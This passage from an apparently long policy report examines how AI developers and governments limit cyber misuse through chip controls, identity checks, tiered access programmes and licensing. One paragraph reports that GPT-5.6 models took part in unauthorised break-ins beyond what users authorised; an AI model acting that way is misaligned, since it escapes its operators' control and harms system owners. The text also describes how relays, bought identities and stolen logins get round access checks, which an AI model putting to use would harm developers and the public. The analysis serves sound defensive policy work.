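The details could still weaken the checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version passed in committee in March allows "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, when random ones would be more effective. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about surprise inspections seems right, because smugglers who know when an inspector is coming can make sure the right servers are there that day.

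### Large training runs and small requests

Hardware controls work best against activities that need a lot of chips in one place for a long time. A training run that uses 100,000 H100s for three months would take 33 years on 750, the most that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Renting 750 chips from each of many unconnected data centres would not help much, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly.

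Smaller training runs are still possible below the threshold. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the late-2024 model on which it built R1. The same training would take about five months on 750 comparable chips.

Running a finished model at scale also takes many chips, but they don't all have to be in one place. The controls can therefore limit large services used by millions of people, though less firmly than they limit training, but they can't limit small-scale use. One of the Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's capacity estimates could produce about 147 output tokens a second in agent work. Twelve million TPP is roughly 300 such chips, which could together produce 44,000 tokens a second. The break-in in the earlier example needs 5 million output tokens, so a cluster that size could generate them in about two minutes and do more than 700 such jobs a day.

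The controls may still reduce misuse indirectly by giving defenders more time before rivals match a restricted model. It is hard to tell how much time they have added, because nobody knows how quickly Chinese developers would have caught up without them, and some of those developers may have used smuggled or rented chips.

An attacker who uses a hosted model doesn't need to buy or rent any chips. The $422 job runs on the developer's own hardware, which is in a legally permitted place and would pass a location check.

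## Verifying who the user is

A developer has to find out something about its customers to stop an attacker who uses its hosted model, usually through identity verification. This is often called know-your-customer (KYC), after the rules that banks follow.

### What a check can establish

A developer may want to know whether there is a real person behind a customer's account, who that person is, whom they work for, and what they intend to do. Good evidence on one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others.

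| Evidence | Real person | Who they are | Whom they work for | What they intend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | Weak | Very weak | None | None |
| Payment card | Some | Some | Only if it is a company card | None |
| Photo ID and live selfie | Strong | Strong | None | None |
| Employer's confirmation | Strong | Some | Strong | Some |
| Pattern of use | Some | Weak | Weak | Some |

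When the bank's security engineer signs up, her payment card shows only that someone with access to it can pay. Her passport and a selfie show that she is the person named in the passport, but not that she works for the bank. Only the bank can confirm that she works there and that her job is to look for flaws in its payment software, and even then she could turn against her employer.

A user's behavior is the most direct evidence of what she intends, but it builds up only after she has access. An account that scans one company's code and then writes repairs looks different from one that scans forty unrelated companies and writes none, though the second could belong to a security consultant with forty clients. An attacker with a genuine passport and no record passes every check a developer can run before granting access, unless the developer also asks for an employer.

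### What the developers ask for

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to pass checks before using its advanced models through the API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the two kinds of check the company now runs. OpenAI asks a business for its legal name, address and, in some cases, a tax or registration number, and may compare them with official records. It asks a person for a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

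OpenAI's staff can't override a result, and the company doesn't give further details about individual decisions. A customer who fails keeps their existing access, but failing can still be a serious setback. In a forum post, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, an independent developer describes completing the check, being told it had succeeded, and then finding the status "Identity rejected" with no way to retry. The developer couldn't use GPT-5.

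Anthropic began asking selected users for a photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI service to check identity this thoroughly. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine account checks. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Someone who fails can retry several times and then contact Anthropic, and a user whose account Anthropic has closed can appeal.

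Anthropic also uses ID checks on accounts it already has doubts about. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesman said the June change to the privacy policy concerned a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal. A user can lose the whole account through a mistake in this check, but only the extra features through a mistake in OpenAI's organisation check.

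### Rules about location and ownership

Some rules depend on where a customer is or who owns the company, and an ID card is poor evidence of either. For example, Anthropic bans firms that are majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or any other region where Anthropic doesn't sell (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). It argues that governments there can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever the subsidiary is, and also mentions the risk of distillation.

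Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a start-up there. The Chinese company's share of the start-up is only 36%, but it controls the start-up through the holding company. The rule would probably apply, because it also covers ownership structures that give such companies control. Checking the passport of the start-up's Singaporean founder would reveal none of this. Anthropic would have to trace the owners through company registers, and some registers don't list them.

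An updated version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, it applies to Anthropic's own apps, Claude's API, and access through cloud providers and resellers, and it covers Russian-controlled companies whatever their employees' citizenship. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that the rule dated from the previous year, although some Russian outlets presented it as a new ban.

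Anthropic may in practice have used nationality as a proxy for location. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic sells Claude. He said that Anthropic closed his paid account as soon as he uploaded his passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported much the same. Anthropic's published policy doesn't mention citizenship, and the company had not commented. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some holders of Chinese passports kept their accounts, while one passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November.

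These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for closing some of the accounts. If it did treat a passport as proof of location, it made an avoidable mistake, because a visa or residence permit would have been better evidence that the man lived in New Zealand.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

Anthropic had published no totals for identity checks or account closures by mid-November, so nobody outside the company could tell how often it got them wrong. Even an accurate check will flag more honest people than attackers if attackers are rare.

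Suppose a service has one million users, of whom 100 are malicious. A check catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 90 malicious users and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users are malicious. For half the flagged users to be malicious, the check could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 honest users.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that honest users who fail one are no more likely than other honest users to fail the other, and the same is true of attackers. Each check then multiplies the odds that a flagged user is malicious:

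odds after = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds that a user is someone the checks are meant to catch start at 1 to 9,999. If a check with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags the user, the odds are multiplied by 90, to about 1 to 111. If a second, equally accurate check also flags the user, they are multiplied by 90 again, to about 81 to 100.

| Checks | Attackers flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
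|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check, equally good and independent | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Second check that half of attackers and 5% of honest users fail | 45 | 500 | 8% |

The third row shows what might happen if both checks look at the text of requests. The bank's engineer asks about software flaws all day, so she will probably set off both. Confirmation from her employer is much closer to an independent check.

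The last row is a guess at how an ID request might work as a second check. Some attackers would give up when asked for a passport, but others would produce one. Some honest users would refuse too, or have no suitable document. Asking for ID is therefore a fairly weak test of intent, though it may be worth doing for other reasons.

Appeals correct some of the mistakes, but they cost money. Suppose each appeal takes a reviewer half an hour at $50 an hour, and an honest user loses $100 of work while waiting. If all 9,999 honest users who fail a single check appeal, reviewing costs about $250,000 and the users lose about $1 million. With two good independent checks, reviewing and lost work together cost about $12,500. If reviewers wrongly reject one honest appeal in 20, about 500 honest users permanently lose their accounts with one check, and about five do with two.

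A check that is nearly always wrong about the people it flags can still be worth running. If each attacker would have caused $1 million of damage, as in the earlier router example, preventing two attacks would more than pay for all those appeals, though the saving would be smaller if the attackers switched to an open-weight model. Honest users are affected most by what happens to them while they are under suspicion, and asking them a question harms them far less than closing their accounts.

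### One identity, many users

So far we have assumed that each account belongs to one user, but an unauthorised relay shares each account among many customers. If verifying an account costs F and n customers share it, the check adds only F/n to each customer's price. A $300 check shared among 100 customers adds $3 each. The developer has also verified only the account holder, not the customers.

Some people sell forged and borrowed identities. Their price matters because a relay has to replace accounts as developers close them. In the earlier price example, a relay paid $40 for an account and charged 14 cents per dollar's worth of tokens. If identity checks raised the account's price to $100, the relay would have to charge a little over 16 cents. The account would have to cost about $2,300 before the relay's price reached the official one.

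The best price data concern a much weaker check, the code that a platform sends to a new user's phone. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks what vendors charge for passing this check on more than 500 platforms. These were the average prices in the year to July 2025:

| Country | Price per phone verification |
|---|---|
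| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. This is some evidence that checking identity at an earlier step raises the price of fake accounts, although it doesn't separate the effect of the ID rules from that of SIM card costs. Even $4.93 is trivial to someone planning a $50,000 break-in, but it matters more to a spammer who needs thousands of accounts. The verifications that buyers pay for also don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

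A document and a live selfie should cost more to bypass than a phone code, but there is no comparable index for them. Qian gives one rough precedent from the identity project Worldcoin, whose iris scans sold on a black market for under $30. That is well below $2,300, though the price of a scan for one system may not be a good guide to the price of a verified account on another.

Developers can still make pooling harder. OpenAI allows only one account per person, so a relay needs a different person for every account, and repeated checks mean it needs the same person again later. Both raise F. To lower n, a developer can restrict how much one account may use, or look for accounts that seem to be used for dozens of unrelated projects at once. These measures depend on how an account is used, so they bring back the problem of false alarms.

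### What verification can deter

Verification deters attackers mainly by raising their risk of getting caught. The attacker in the earlier example expects to make about $44,600. Suppose that getting caught would be as bad for them as losing $500,000, counting prison and lost income. If giving a real name raises the chance of getting caught by more than about 9 percentage points, the attack is no longer worth it. The $5 or $30 price of a false identity has almost no effect by comparison.

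The deterrent therefore works best on people who use their own names and live where the police might act, such as an employee tempted to attack a former employer. It works much less well on a criminal group abroad. *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, points out that American subpoenas have little force in some countries. The deterrent also does little to stop an attacker who goes through a relay.

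Verification also makes bans easier to enforce, because someone who loses an account needs another person's identity to open a new one, rather than just a new email address and a phone code. That is enough to stop many casual abusers. A developer that records where its customers live or what citizenship they hold can apply a rule to some of them without cutting off everyone, as Anthropic did after the June order on foreign nationals.

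### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks create a record that someone could steal. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the IDs and selfies of Anthropic's users. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, such as when it reviews an appeal, but says it doesn't keep copies or use them to train its models. That limits how widely the images spread, but someone who broke into Persona could still steal them, and users can't replace their faces the way they can replace a passport.

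Outside contractors are sometimes hacked. *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Geudens, 2026) describes a breach through a company that served recycling centres in 82 Belgian municipalities, which exposed data on about 1.2 million people. The company wasn't an identity-checking firm, but like those firms it held personal data on behalf of others.

The risk grows with the number of people a developer checks. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a breach, and each person whose data leaks loses $100 on average. If the developer checks all one million users, the expected loss is $2 million a year. If it checks only the 10,089 users flagged in the base-rate example, the expected loss is about $20,000. This is a strong argument for selective checks like Anthropic's, provided the developer deletes data it no longer needs.

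A user's requests may be more sensitive than their ID. The Cato Institute argues that records of companies' security work would show which companies had unrepaired flaws, giving anyone who stole the records a list of targets. It also expects researchers and journalists to ask fewer questions about how attacks work if they think the government may read what they ask. A developer can reduce these risks by storing names separately from requests and linking them only during an investigation, but some users will not trust the developer to do so.

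Borrowed identities also harm the people they belong to, many of whom live in poor countries. Qian warns that a face scan used to open a Claude account could later be used to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the person scanned to deal with the consequences. Stricter checks keep some attackers out, but they also make these identities more valuable and so may increase the trade in them.

People without the right documents lose access altogether. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts photocopies, digital IDs, student cards, temporary paper IDs or expired documents. OpenAI also requires the document to come from a country or territory on its list. A refugee whose passport has expired may be unable to pass the check, however harmless their work. An employer or university could vouch for some of these people, but a volunteer who maintains free software often has neither.

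### What happened when banks checked customers

Banks have decades of experience verifying who their customers are. In the United States, they must report every cash transaction above $10,000 and identify the person making it, even if they have known the customer for years. According to figures cited by the Cato Institute, the rules cost $59 billion in a single year and produced 28 million reports, but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, or about one for every 100,000 reports.

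The Cato Institute opposes broad KYC rules for AI, and its comparison makes the banking rules look worse than they probably are. It counts only the IRS's investigations, although other agencies use the reports too, and it leaves out crimes the rules deterred. The cost it uses also covers much more than investigating tax crime. Still, investigators did face the base-rate problem on a national scale. Congress found in 2001 that the number of reports was interfering with law enforcement, seven years after it had told the Treasury to cut one type of report by at least 30%.

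Criminals also adapted by splitting large deposits into amounts below $10,000, and Congress made that a crime too. Splitting a job among several AI developers' models is easier than visiting several banks, and a user who moves to an open-weight model has no account for a developer to report.

Companies that make DNA to order have an advantage over banks and AI developers because they can examine the exact sequence a customer wants and have to send it to a physical address. A request to an AI model is more like a cash deposit, since an honest customer and a criminal can make the same one. Developers that copy the banks' approach should therefore expect many reports about honest people. Even the Cato Institute accepts detailed checks when a developer gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. The developer then has few customers to investigate, and each has a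 reason to cooperate.

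## Tiered access programmes

In a tiered programme, only customers who want riskier abilities have to pass detailed checks and accept closer monitoring. Everyone else gets a model with strict safeguards.

### Matching abilities to users

To set up tiers, a developer sorts the model's abilities by how much harm they could do, sorts its customers by how far it trusts them, and decides which customers can use which abilities. It then monitors use, gives more access to customers who show that they need it, and removes those who break the rules.

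OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how responses differ by access level. When a user asked for code to exploit a published flaw in popular web software, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help detect the flaw instead. The version for verified defenders wrote the code and a vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asked for a test against a live website, that version refused. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had released to a smaller group, agreed.

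Admitting an applicant does more good than harm on average if

(1 − p)b > pd

An applicant should get access if p, the chance that they are an impostor, is below b / (b + d), where b is the damage an honest applicant would prevent and d is the damage an impostor would cause.

Suppose an independent researcher with top-tier access would prevent $10,000 of damage and an impostor would cause $1 million. The developer then has to be 99% sure that an applicant is genuine before granting that access. If a lower tier keeps 80% of the benefit but lets an impostor do only a tenth of the damage, the developer needs to be only about 93% sure, so it can admit people it would have to turn away from the top tier.

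A hospital that would prevent $200,000 of damage should get into the top tier if the developer is at least 83% sure it is genuine. Small applicants therefore need the strongest proof under this rule, though they usually have the least to show. The required certainty falls as open-weight models improve. If an impostor could do half the damage with a free model, admitting them adds $500,000 of damage, and the developer can accept a 2% rather than a 1% chance that the researcher is an impostor.

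### Three approaches and three applicants

Differential access is the strategy of shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers. It has three main versions, which get stricter as the model gets more dangerous. Under "promote access", the developer makes the model widely available and helps defenders adopt it. Under "manage access", the developer vets users and controls which of the model's abilities each can use. Under "deny by default", only a few selected defenders get the model, and the developer may offer everyone else a service instead, such as testing their systems.

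| Applicant | Promote access | Manage access | Deny by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with a small IT team | Gets the model, with training and credits | Gets it if it can keep it secure, or through a security firm | Gets tests and repairs but not the model |
| Independent researcher | Gets the model | Gets it after an identity check, with monitoring | Gets nothing directly |
| Impostor posing as a researcher | Gets the model | May get in, but risks exposure | Stays out unless they steal a member's login |

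The hospital's main problem is often a shortage of staff who could use the model, so permission alone helps it little. The researcher has the skill but no institution to vouch for them. Managed access suits the researcher best, but it also gives the impostor the best chance of passing a check, because the impostor can submit nearly the same application as the researcher.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting AI systems themselves into three tiers. "AI for Learning" covers small models that anyone may use anonymously or download. "AI for Exploration" is for research and business, with registration and identity checks that tighten as models get stronger. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is open only to vetted organisations, which must keep full records of who used it.

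Toh and Jain assess each system's capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. An agent that can work unsupervised for long periods could therefore go into the top tier even if its other abilities are modest. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers, because nobody checks the tiers developers assign to their own systems.

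The hospital could qualify for the top tier, but the researcher would have to join an organisation and the impostor would have to create a fake one. Read literally, the proposal would also take Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra off general sale, since both are at the frontier. That seems far too restrictive when most customers want help with documents or code. Anthropic sells one model with two sets of safeguards, which excludes fewer people as long as the safeguards work.

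### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first release of Mythos was close to deny by default. On 7 April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to a group of large companies, the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The companies included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each of the roughly 50 initial partners. Once the credits ran out, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times the price of Mythos 5.2 today.

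The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have fixed both.

By June, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is about 200 per partner in two months, which is strong evidence that the model helps defenders find flaws. But the total doesn't show how many have been repaired.

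Anthropic then admitted about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says they included power, water and healthcare companies, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access. In October Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with its tiered Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing members into the highest tier.

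### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started with a broader programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a separate route for organisations. In April it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations that then had access to Mythos Preview.

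The highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled software without its source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, initially for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

Since August the programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen requests to OpenAI's general models, and is meant for most defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research, such as writing exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

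| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, Blue adds almost nothing to ordinary access, and nearly all the change comes with Red. The test leaves out routine defensive tasks, where Blue should help more. It also measures willingness to answer rather than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

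OpenAI also uses the programme to stagger releases. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of Daybreak organisations in September and was due to reach paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is too short for most repairs. OpenAI's separate decision to restrict Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers provided the lasting protection.

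OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November, and said all approved Red customers would get it over the following weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

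Accounts differ on how many of these flaws are now fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says owners have patched all of them. CNA says only that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes and that OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

Vetting users doesn't stop a model from doing more than its user authorised. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were involved in unauthorised break-ins over the summer, and a model with fewer safeguards has fewer barriers to doing the same while working for an honest customer. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope a researcher sets, partly with a simulation of one of those break-ins, and added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model.

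### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules for three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Testing power grids or payment networks between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
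| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Our bank's security engineer would probably need only Defense Access. The bank would apply with its registration details, a description of its security work and a statement that it has certain account protections. To get Red Team Access for its own testers, it would also have to show that it has a real security programme, for example with an industry certificate or the security section of its annual report. It would have to name the team's lead and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

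A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can instead provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or report. An impostor could fake some of this, but it would take far more time and money than paying to use someone else's passport.

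An impostor would probably find it easiest to get Defense Access as an individual, which requires a paid plan, an ID and a description of their security work. Anthropic limits the damage by withholding the more offensive abilities and normally requiring members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It forbids some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, at every tier. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

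An attacker might also steal a member's login instead of applying. If each user has a 1% chance per year of having their login stolen, an organisation with 75 users has a 53% chance of losing at least one, and an organisation with 25 users has a 22% chance. This is a good reason to cap users in the higher tiers. Better account security helps even more. Cutting each user's risk to 0.1% would lower the chance for 75 users to about 7%. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and from 15 December Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even for its lowest tier.

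### Biology

The biology programmes are smaller and rely more on institutions. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. It uses this information to tell well-run laboratories from people with no legitimate scientific need. A scientist working alone would struggle to meet these requirements, even if the project were harmless.

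Anthropic's Fable models block professional biology questions, so when the company expanded its support for scientists, it limited biology and chemistry researchers to its less powerful Opus models. It was also working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, and said at the time that it had enrolled the first participants. Researchers can now apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval doesn't carry over between fields, so a security team that gets Mythos through the cyber programme is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

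The safeguards may have little effect on scientific work outside the blocked topics. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A physicist may never notice the safeguards while a virologist may find the model useless, and the average scores don't show that difference.

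### Who gets left out

Volunteers who maintain widely used free software have a strong claim to access. Andrew O'Shei (2026), who teaches app development in Paris, argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting favours companies with large security budgets and leaves these volunteers exposed to automated attacks. O'Shei accepts that a head start for defenders is welcome but doubts that it will protect everyone else once similar models spread.

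Both companies have answered part of this complaint. Anthropic lets individual maintainers apply for Defense Access but not for the higher tiers, and OpenAI accepts individuals in both Blue and Red. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April. In August it added $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects for free.

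When someone else finds flaws on maintainers' behalf, the maintainers don't have to apply for access, but they still have to fix the flaws. If each of OpenAI's 304 critical Linux findings took two hours to review, one person would need about 15 weeks of full-time work. Linux has many paid developers to share this work, but a project with one volunteer may need funding for that person's time more than it needs a better model.

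Some skilled researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own completion rates support this complaint for exploit work. OpenAI says people who need the restricted abilities can apply for Red, which is reasonable if approval comes quickly.

Institutions outside the United States face extra obstacles. All the partners Anthropic named at Glasswing's launch were American, although the June expansion was much broader. Anthropic now reviews every new applicant for its top tier together with the US government. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* says it also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. That risk is real, but taking it into account means a hospital can be denied access because of national laws it can't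 change. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations abroad.

Discounts also favour American organisations. OpenAI promises every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the United States access to Daybreak Blue at half price. It has also committed $1 billion to subsidised access and support for essential services, starting in the United States and extending later to partner countries, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. A water company in Ohio may therefore get help months before one in Ghana that needs it more.

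### Power over the security industry

Companies that sell security products gain a commercial advantage from early access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI developers now help decide which defenders can compete. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were all in Glasswing from the start. When Anthropic introduced its new tiers, existing members moved to the top tier without a new review for current models, while a rival applying in October had to be reviewed.

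Both developers have begun to open this market. In June OpenAI created a scheme that lets approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In October Anthropic was accepting applications only from firms whose own staff use the model on a customer's behalf. By December it also accepted some defensive products, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. A hospital without security staff could benefit from either arrangement.

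Anthropic still doesn't allow outside firms to use the programme to build products that let customers prompt the model freely. This makes sense for safety, because Anthropic hasn't vetted those customers. But Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, so it is deciding what its competitors may offer. The Next Web similarly points out that OpenAI's $1 billion lowers the cost of defence but also puts OpenAI's models in the systems that run water treatment and regional banks.

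These conflicts of interest would matter less if the admission rules were precise. OpenAI said in April that it wanted to use "objective criteria", but in June it listed an applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem among the factors it weighs. A famous company can make that case more easily than a new one. OpenAI does say that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to its cyber models.

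Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence for Red Team Access is much clearer, although providing that evidence doesn't guarantee approval either. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Publishing every detail would help impostors prepare, so some discretion is probably unavoidable. An outside body could review refusals for favouritism without revealing those details. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the right long-term home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing.

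### Access for outside evaluators

Independent evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, need a different kind of access than customers do. If they can use only the version sold to customers, they may not be able to tell whether the model lacks an ability or a filter blocked the answer. Some tests require access to a version without safeguards, to the model's internal calculations, or even to its weights.

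Deeper access to an AI system increases what an evaluator could leak or a thief could steal. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates six kinds of evaluator access, from sending questions to using the developer's computers, against seven security risks. The risks include theft of the model, stolen logins and access that continues after the evaluation ends. The paper, published by RUSI with support from Google, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

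Hurel and colleagues find that developers withhold access because they fear leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. They recommend shared definitions of access levels, and giving evaluators only the access a test requires, for only as long as it takes. A developer could then open up the model's internals for a two-week test and close them afterwards. Shared definitions would also make refusals easier to judge, because a developer that turned down a standard request would have to explain which risk it couldn't manage.

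Evaluators don't fit neatly into tiers based on trust and need, because they may have to report findings the developer doesn't want. Toh and Jain treat them as a separate class with access to both upper tiers in their scheme. A developer that can remove an evaluator as freely as it removes a customer has some power over the results, so evaluators need firmer rights than customers do.

### Withholding a discovery

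Sometimes a result that a model has already produced is itself dangerous. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about restricting access to findings in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret.

Access to a model is easier to control than the spread of what people discover with it. A developer can close a customer's account, but it can't make the customer forget a method of attack, and a short description may be enough to pass it on. When a flaw affects one program, the finder can tell its maintainers privately and publish the details after the repair. A weakness in a widely used cryptographic method could affect thousands of products with different owners, so repairs would take much longer and more people would have to know about the weakness before it was fixed.

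Secrecy also keeps out researchers who could check the finding or design replacements for the vulnerable methods. Withholding the finding, like restricting a model, protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery, and the developers can't know when that will be. The strongest case is for immediately telling the people who can replace those methods, and publishing the details once they have done so.

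## Licensing and government approval

Under a licensing system, the law forbids an activity unless an authority, usually part of a government, has approved it. A company can change the rules of its own access programme or make exceptions whenever it likes, but it cannot change or waive a licensing requirement. In June 2026 the US government required a licence for access to AI models for the first time.

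### The parts of a licence

Every licensing rule has a trigger, which determines who has to apply. It also needs a decision-maker, a standard for decisions, a time limit and a way to appeal. In the American rule on selling H200 chips to China, the trigger is the chip's performance and destination, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides, and the standard is the list of conditions it published in January.

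A deadline for licensing decisions means little unless the rule also sets out what happens when the authority misses it. Approving late applications by default lets dangerous models through when the authority is slow, while refusing them by default holds up harmless ones.

A government can license the developer, the release of a particular model, or the user. In other fields, governments license firms such as banks, individual products such as medicines, and people who handle explosives.

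| Who or what needs the licence | What the authority examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Security, staff and safety procedures | A well-run company can still release a dangerous model |
| Release of a model | The model's abilities and safeguards | Once approved, the model is open to good and bad users alike |
| User | Identity, need and security | Many applications, nearly all of them harmless |

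Only a user licence could distinguish the bank's security engineer from her attacker, but it would have the same base-rate problem that developers face when they check identities.

### The proposals of 2023

Licensing was a popular idea in Washington in 2023. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards for the most capable models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body. Congress did not pass a licensing law, and the Biden administration relied on voluntary commitments from the leading companies.

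One argument for licensing is that the threat of a lawsuit can give an AI company too little reason to be careful. A company worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion in court, even if its model does $50 billion of damage. Courts also act after the damage, which is too late if the model's weights are already on thousands of computers.

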